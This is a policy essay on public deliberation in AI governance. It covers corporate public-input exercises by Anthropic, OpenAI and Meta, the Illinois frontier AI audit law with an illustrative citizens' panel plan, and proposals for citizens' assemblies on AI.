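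The public's model and the standard model scored about equally on a test of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, with a particularly large improvement on disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Huang and colleagues report a barely significant advantage for the standard model on harmlessness, whereas Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

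The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. This is encouraging evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. However, the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed the public's principles. They also used the same training prompts for both models, and some of the public's principles may have had little bearing on those prompts.

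### What Anthropic has done with public input since

Participants had read that their votes would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". But the two models were for research, and only one principle from the exercise reached a released product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) states that the company added a principle on understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities because of the public's input, but most of the constitution stayed the same.

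Adopting one principle out of 75 is a small result, though about half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution. The evidence that the exercise had influence is clearer than for most of the recommendations that governments adopted. Anthropic's earlier published constitution had no close equivalent to the new principle, and Anthropic credited the exercise with the addition.

Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the new text as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. External experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped with it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The 2023 participants had backed a principle on respecting human rights. Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) points out that the new constitution never uses the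 term "human rights", although it covers several such rights, including privacy and equal treatment.

Anthropic has continued to ask outsiders for their views, but in other ways. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic wants to use these discussions when revising the constitution and deciding which behaviour to test. The participants are specialists rather than people chosen by lot. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions that the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. This left out everyone who doesn't use Claude, and each person answered alone.

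Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution also doesn't specify who must approve amendments. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* asks Anthropic to disclose more about how it uses the document in training, since much of the wording is deliberately open. Anthropic documented the 2023 experiment better in this respect, publishing the votes, the code and a list of its own judgement calls.

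### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to it. *Collective alignment* (August 2025), also from OpenAI, describes a more developed version of these studies with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the US.

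Staff selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each participant worked through five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Spec itself or talk to one another. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

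The 80% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks. If OpenAI compared answers in pairs, as seems likely, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because of that training.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally but never showed participants the final versions, whereas a Danish or French panel would have voted on its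 own text.

The company adopted some changes, including one to its rule on political content, and announced that they would appear in the next release of the Spec. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences. It objected to the tailored messages because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. Participants had judged single conversations, so they had no reason to consider the effect of a campaign sending millions of such messages. The objection is sound, but a panel could have considered it and responded.

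OpenAI published the survey data along with its decisions, which makes its refusals easier to examine than most of the Scottish Government's. It also acknowledged that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec, which are the ones that matter most to the company.

### The Meta and Stanford forums

Meta's Community Forums, set up to get public views on questions about its products, have involved real discussion. From 2022, the company ran some of them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, beginning with one on bullying. They use the deliberative poll, the format that South Korea chose for its two reactors. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the forum on generative AI. By 2025, two forums on chatbots and agents had included 1,500 people from six countries, according to Tech Policy Press, and participants were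 open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

Other companies then joined. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. The 503 participants met online in small groups and questioned experts. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy, a safeguard that neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI exercise had.

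Participants were comfortable with AI agents for low-risk tasks but wary of them in medicine and finance. After discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or needed the user's approval before acting. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. The approval requirement is close to an actionable recommendation, since anyone can check whether a payment agent asks for approval before it pays.

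However, a deliberative poll produces no joint text, so each company decides what the results require. Cohere's chief AI officer responded that the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", and Meta's representative welcomed the collaboration. Neither named anything their company would change. Stanford has announced a larger forum for 2026, which would be much more useful if each company published a reply.

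Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, once told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using public input was "very real". After leaving Meta, Rose wrote in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that many early experiments with public input on AI were seen as "nice to have" and easily kept separate from core decisions. Rose did not name Meta's experiments as examples and still considers its programme one of the most ambitious at any private company.

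### Who decides what to ask

The companies have mostly asked how a model or agent should behave. This is a practical question because a company can change that behaviour on its own, ordinary people can judge an answer without technical training, and outsiders can test the result. Claude 3 came out about five months after Anthropic announced its experiment, while the studies of town halls and climate assemblies had to follow recommendations for years.

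But many of the larger decisions concern whether to build a system, when to release it and who may use it. According to Shany, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The participants in 2023 had voted on a chatbot's manners and honesty, so the company could have learned little from their votes about either use.

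Companies give several reasons for not acting alone on the largest of these questions. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI would probably be a good thing, but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would pull ahead (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). A panel that told Anthropic to pause might therefore achieve little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to require technical testing of the most powerful models, as they do for aircraft, which would take part of the decision away from companies. OpenAI says it is holding back on more consequential changes to its Spec because they need more deliberation and expert advice than a survey provides.

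These are stronger reasons against letting a survey make the decision than against asking the public at all. Six companies have already commissioned a forum together, so they could ask participants what each company should do if the others agreed to the same limit. Panels make up for participants' lack of expertise by hearing from experts. Yet Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reports that the groups Anthropic intended to invite to its planned discussions on how to pause development were policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies.

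Huang and colleagues warned that their own work did not cover companies' governance decisions and could do harm by distracting from them. That seems right, although a company that never asked the public how its AI should behave might not have asked about anything bigger either.

Some critics want to take control of the deliberation away from companies. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public, and a company would have to train a model on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Companies could refuse, but few would want to lose the business. This would give citizens real power over a model's rules, but not over whether anyone should build it.

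Kyi and colleagues come closer to that question with a proposal for "consent assemblies". Members chosen by lot would hear from the different sides and decide whether people's data could be used for a given purpose, such as training generative AI, and on what conditions. Like the South Australians who considered nuclear waste, they could refuse. Nobody has yet tested the idea, and an assembly would need legal force to stop a company that disagreed.

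## Planning a panel on a frontier AI decision

Most of the earlier lessons are about how panel members and officials behave, so they should hold for frontier AI too. But one of their assumptions, that members can see the main evidence, doesn't hold. Frontier AI also differs from most earlier subjects in its speed of change, its secrecy, the depth of expert disagreement, the power of a few companies and its effects across borders. Each difference calls for a change in the panel's design, though every change has a limit.

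### Speed of change

The scope of a recommendation on frontier AI can change even if its wording stays the same. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a law-firm briefing, reports that only a handful of models pass this threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts hold, a recommendation that a state inspect "every frontier model" would require a few inspections at first and hundreds a few years later.

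Members can add a review date to a recommendation, along with a trigger, which is an event that reopens the question early. They might write, "Reconsider this by January 2030, or as soon as the law covers more than 50 models." This trigger works only if someone outside the companies counts the models and someone has a duty to act on the count.

Organisers could set up a standing panel and replace a third of its members each year, so that most of them always know the subject. But after a year or two of briefings, the members no longer resemble the public they came from, and lobbyists know whom to approach. For a single law, bringing the original panel back for a day is probably enough.

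Illinois state representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill under which the attorney general would review the evidence every year from 2028 and could update definitions such as "frontier model". It would require the attorney general to consider input from stakeholders, and lists academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies as examples, but doesn't mention the public.

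### Commercial and security secrecy

A different law, which Illinois did adopt, could limit what a panel sees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) exempts several kinds of record from freedom of information requests, including reports of serious safety incidents, companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers. Some of this secrecy protects the public, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could help the next person. But some may only spare a company embarrassment, and a panel member can't tell from a blacked-out page which reason applies.

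One response is a vetted summary, in which a few people whom the company or government trusts with the full documents tell the members what they can. Ideally, the readers would be two people who disagree about AI risk, and they would sign a single text that notes anything either would have put differently. Members could then send questions, and the readers could answer "yes", "no" or "we can't tell you".

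Members still have to trust the readers, whose work they can't check. If a decision depends on one secret fact, a panel is the wrong body to make it. A panel can, however, give good advice on secrecy rules, such as what a company may withhold, from whom and for how long.

### Expert disagreement about severe risks

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely one is. Panel members can't settle this, and averaging the experts' estimates would give a number that nobody believes. A facilitator can instead ask members how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the proposal to be worthwhile.

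In this invented example, an inspection programme would cost $10 million a year and prevent one in five incidents, each of which would cause $1 billion of damage. If the chance of an incident is 0.1% a year, the programme saves an average of 0.001 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or only $200,000 a year. At 10% it saves $20 million, and at 5% it breaks even. The facilitator can therefore ask each expert whether the chance is above or below 5%, and why. If one expert estimates 10% and another 40%, their disagreement doesn't affect this decision, because the programme saves more than it costs at either figure.

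The arithmetic leaves out a lot. Deaths don't convert neatly into dollars, and experts would also dispute the "one in five". Some fear losses far above $1 billion, which would justify the programme at a much lower probability. If the experts' answers fall on both sides of the threshold, members have to decide how cautious to be. They are entitled to make that judgement, but their report should present it as a judgement rather than a finding about which experts are right.

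A shared definition of the risk also helps panelists discuss the same thing. The Illinois Act, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

### Power held by a few companies

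A panel on frontier AI can address requests to each of the main companies by name, as well as to the government that regulates them. Companies pay attention to state law. According to Mondaq, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the rules of all three states on the day the Illinois House passed the Act. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market.

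The penalties are small, however. In Illinois the audit requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, and $3 million for each later one. A company may care more about bad publicity than about the fine, which is a good reason for a panel to consider what companies have to publish.

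A panel also depends on the companies for witnesses, because they employ many of the people who understand the systems. Former employees may be more candid, but confidentiality agreements can restrict what they say. The Illinois Act protects safety staff who report a severe danger to state or federal authorities, but not someone who tells a citizen panel.

### Effects across borders

The three state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, wherever the company is based. A panel of Illinois residents could therefore influence models that people use worldwide. Organisers can invite witnesses from other countries, or give panels elsewhere the same question and briefing pack and compare the answers. If panels in Chicago, Nairobi and Seoul all want the same safeguard, a company can't easily dismiss it as a local preference.

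But several panels aren't equivalent to a vote of the world's population, and no world body can order a company to follow their advice. A strict rule in Illinois doesn't apply to a model that a company builds and sells only elsewhere.

### Who can change the Illinois audits

Illinois is a useful test of these ideas because it is the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the Act's safety requirements, which include following the company's own published safety framework. The report must also describe any important departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

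This leaves at least two important issues unresolved. The audit tests whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with lax rules could pass. The Act also lets companies redact the copies they give to state officials, though it provides for officials who hold an unredacted copy.

The audits were the most disputed part of the bill. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Lawmakers then clarified what the audits should include and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

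The Act gives no one the power to add to the audits by rule, so changing what they must cover takes an amendment by the General Assembly, the state legislature. An organiser should ask a lawyer whether other Illinois law gives anyone that power. A panel can advise the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security on the next decision with a set date, which is what updates to the Act, if any, to recommend. The agency must include any recommended updates in a report to the General Assembly and the governor by 1 January 2029.

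New York would suit some other questions better. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a similar report a year earlier, from 1 January 2028, and the state office that writes it can also make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A panel could advise that office on how companies should report safety incidents. However, New York doesn't require yearly audits.

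### An illustrative plan for 2027

The following plan is an illustration. Nobody has agreed to it, and the costs are rough estimates.

The agency would commission the panel and be its main recipient, and a university would run it. Because the agency can only recommend changes to the Act, Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, would also agree in writing to seek a committee hearing on the results. The remit would read:

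> From 2028, large AI developers must pay for a yearly independent audit. Should auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety rules, or also whether those rules are good enough? What should every published audit contain that a company may not black out? Who in state government should see the rest? What else should the agency cover in its January 2029 report?

The university would choose 50 adults by lottery from across Illinois, pay them, and aim to have at least 40 stay to the end. It would balance the group by age, gender, schooling, region and level of worry about AI, since people already alarmed or excited by the subject may be more likely to volunteer.

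| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | The agency and sponsors sign the remit and the terms of reply. The agency leaves a sealed note of the changes it already expects to recommend. |
| April to June | The university posts 15,000 invitations and draws the panel. |
| July and August | Critics from each side check the briefing pack. |
| September | First weekend: members learn about the Act, audits and the main risks. |
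| October | Second weekend: members question witnesses and write rough drafts. Officials and lawyers then comment in writing. |
| November | Third weekend: members revise the text and vote. |
| 1 December | The panel publishes its report. |
| 1 March 2028 | The agency and the companies give a first reply. |
| October 2028 | Members return for a day to read the audits published so far and amend their advice. |
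| 1 January 2029 | The agency's report is due, with a final reply to each recommendation. |

Few audit reports may be public by the October 2028 meeting, because the Act requires a company to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for completing the audit. In March the organisers should ask each company when it expects to publish, and move the meeting if necessary. They can't move it far, because the agency needs the advice before it finishes its own report.

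The project might cost about $600,000. That allows $175,000 for members' pay, travel, hotels and childcare (50 people for seven days at $500 each per day), $250,000 for recruitment, organisers and facilitators, $125,000 for evidence and venues, and $50,000 for a separate team to track the results into 2029. The Act lets the agency charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering it. If lawyers agree that a panel counts as administration, the companies would pay for it without choosing the question or the speakers. Otherwise the agency would need a state grant or money from several foundations.

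Evidence is the hardest part, because no Illinois audits will exist in 2027. The organisers could ask an experienced auditor to write a mock report on an invented company, in a full and a redacted version. Members would read the redacted version first, write down how safe they thought the company was, and then read the full version to see what they had missed. People on both sides would need to check the report, since its author could make redaction look harmless or sinister.

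The witnesses would include TechNet, Secure AI (a non-profit that supported the audits), auditors from a large accounting firm and a small specialist one, company safety staff, a security expert, and two researchers who disagree about severe risks. If the companies allowed it, two vetted readers would study real company documents and summarise what the public versions leave out.

Members would vote in secret. A proposal would need two thirds of the votes cast to become a recommendation, and the report would list any that fell short as open questions, with the count. Any dissenter could add a statement. If 45 members voted, one recommendation might look like this (invented):

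> By 1 January 2029, the agency should recommend that the General Assembly require every large frontier developer to give the agency and the attorney general its full, unredacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it. At present the state can't tell whether a company has hidden a danger or an embarrassment. We accept that the state will need secure storage and trained staff, and that companies will pay for them through their fees. If anyone steals or leaks a report, the agency should stop collecting full reports until an outside expert confirms that it has fixed the problem. The General Assembly should review the rule in 2031. We adopted this recommendation by 32 votes to 13. Thirteen members signed this minority statement: "An office that holds every company's full audit would be an obvious target for thieves, and a stolen report might show how to get around a model's safeguards. Officials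 should read the full reports on company premises, as auditors may have to. We would support the majority's rule if an independent security test found that the agency could keep the reports safe."

An official who read both texts would learn that all 45 members wanted the state to see the full reports and disagreed only about where it should see them. Either version would require a change in the law. The agency could begin with the security test, which would be useful even if the General Assembly later chose the minority's version.

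In its final reply, the agency would accept, change, reject or pass on each recommendation and give its reasons. The companies' reply in March 2028 would be voluntary, but it could bring quicker results, because nothing in the Act stops a company from sending the state more than the law requires. Schweikert reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so asking them first would be reasonable.

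The plan's main weakness is that the agency receiving the panel's advice can't change the law. Even if the agency recommends everything the panel wanted, the General Assembly elected in November 2028 could ignore it. The Act also lets companies follow a federal standard instead if the agency judges it equivalent, and that standard need not include anything the panel asked for.

### Openings in Ireland, Britain and the UN

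Of three current proposals for public deliberation on AI, Ireland's has the closest tie to political decision-makers, because a parliamentary committee backs it. In December 2025 the Irish parliament's committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly as one of 85 recommendations (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee repeated the call on 9 June 2026. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI would affect every sector and that earlier assemblies had created momentum for action (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

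The government would have to set up the assembly, and there is no sign yet that it has agreed. When reporters asked the prime minister, Micheál Martin, about AI and jobs in October 2026, he spoke of a forum for trade unions and other stakeholders, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). Such a forum could be useful, but it would leave out workers no organisation represents.

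The proposed subject, "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", is even broader than the subjects that led earlier AI panels to give general advice. A narrower subject could come from the work of Ireland's AI Office, which opened in the summer of 2026 to coordinate how the country applies the EU's AI Act, as The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reports. Companies now have to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and to identify AI-generated images, audio and video. The office could ask an assembly where people most need these notices and which breaches regulators should pursue first.

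The British proposal came out of a one-day event at the University of Edinburgh, where 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public discussed AI. One of the main recommendations in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* is that the UK government set up a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI and society. Because this was a meeting of stakeholders, it shows interest within British institutions but doesn't show that an informed cross-section of the public wants an assembly.

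The university's announcement mentions no duty on ministers to reply. Without such a duty, a permanent assembly could produce a report every year that nobody uses. Its supporters might do better to offer a parliamentary committee one panel on one inquiry, then ask for a permanent body if the committee finds the advice helpful. That panel could take up a question from the same event, where participants wanted the government to clarify who is legally responsible when a clinical decision involving AI harms a patient.

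In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes linking panels and community assemblies around the world to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to meet for the first time in July 2026, and to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Leaders would create "docking points" where they would hear and consider the assemblies' and panels' results. Funders would pay for local assemblies and the institutions that connect them to global meetings, and practitioners would share good evidence and briefing material.

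The idea deals sensibly with effects across borders, because people could deliberate in their own language about the AI they encounter. But a docking point could be anything from a place on the agenda to a stall in the lobby, so organisers should ask who will attend, how long the item will last and who has to respond. Even a good response wouldn't bind companies, because the meeting can't order them to do anything, so each assembly also needs a recipient in its own country. The Geneva summit could start with the proposals from the assembly at EPFL, since they came from the host country.

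### AI agents in place of citizens

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system in which an AI agent interviews a person about a policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI drafts and revises the policy. All eight researchers list Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

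They hope agents could represent people in far more discussions than anyone has time for, including technical ones and ones that depend on confidential information. The last kind is especially relevant to audits, since a company might let an agent read a document that it would never show to 50 members of the public.

The first experiment used simulated people to produce 1,000 policies on how to govern swarms of AI agents. The agents suggested some interesting rules, such as protecting an agent that reports another's bad behaviour. But every discussion ended as early as possible, because the agents already agreed and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. Human panels can also settle for wording that nobody objects to, but these agents seem to have agreed even faster.

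The researchers then had agents divide a budget among four priorities, which required trade-offs. They measured each person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the person's own. Suppose you wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80 points.

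In 5,947 such discussions, people had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral Large had less than the rest. A system like this would favour people who know how to instruct an agent. Using it for advice on auditing Anthropic or Google would also be awkward if those companies' models represented the citizens or wrote the policy.

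In the final experiment, 746 people from the US tried three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. The researchers conclude that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure uses one of three satisfaction measures; the reported effects on the other two imply about 58% and 40%. On fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap.

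None of the methods had people talk to one another, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a panel. When the researchers asked participants to imagine discussing the policy with other people, about half still preferred the agents. But 80% were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system. A participant whose agent speaks for them also misses most of the discussion, and may not be able to explain or defend the result to an official.

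Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. In the Illinois plan, agents could interview 2,000 residents before the first weekend and give the panel a list of concerns, including rare ones that 50 people might miss. They could also help members find weak points in a draft recommendation by arguing against it. The organisers would need to use models from several companies, set a fixed message length and vary the speaking order. Letting agents read confidential audits and vote would be a mistake, because no citizen could check why an agent voted as it did.

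### Too slow, too easily steered or unfit for technical questions

A panel that needs most of a year is too slow for some AI decisions. Under the Illinois Act, a company has 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No panel could help with the response in that time, or with a decision to release a model next week. But a panel could advise the agency beforehand on what to tell the public after an incident.

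Laws move more slowly. Illinois passed its Act in May 2026, but audits start in 2028 and an agency report is due by 2029, which leaves plenty of time for a panel before either. If AI changes greatly in the meantime, the changes will affect the legislators' work as much as the panel's.

The worry about funders is harder to answer. A company that pays for a panel may want to hear that its safeguards are adequate, and a foundation that fears catastrophe may want the opposite. Either can get the answer it wants by choosing the question and the witnesses, without editing the panel's text. Publishing the contract, giving critics from both sides a say over the witness list and taking money from funders who disagree would help. These measures work less well if the organisers hope the same funder will pay for their next panel. The objection is strongest when one company funds the panel, supplies the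 evidence and receives the advice. The Illinois agency isn't neutral either, since it might prefer recommendations that create little work for it.

Lay members shouldn't decide technical questions, such as whether 10²⁶ operations is the right threshold or whether a particular test would reveal that a model can help make a weapon. Specialists can get these wrong too, but lay members have no good way to correct their mistakes. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle other questions, such as what companies should be allowed to keep secret and how much delay or expense is worth accepting for more safety.

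Many decisions contain both kinds. Whether auditors should judge the quality of a company's safety rules depends partly on whether they can do it reliably, which TechNet and Didech disputed. Members could recommend that auditors make this judgement once an independent body has published a standard for it, and that until then they list the risks the company's rules don't cover. Specialists would still have to write the standard.
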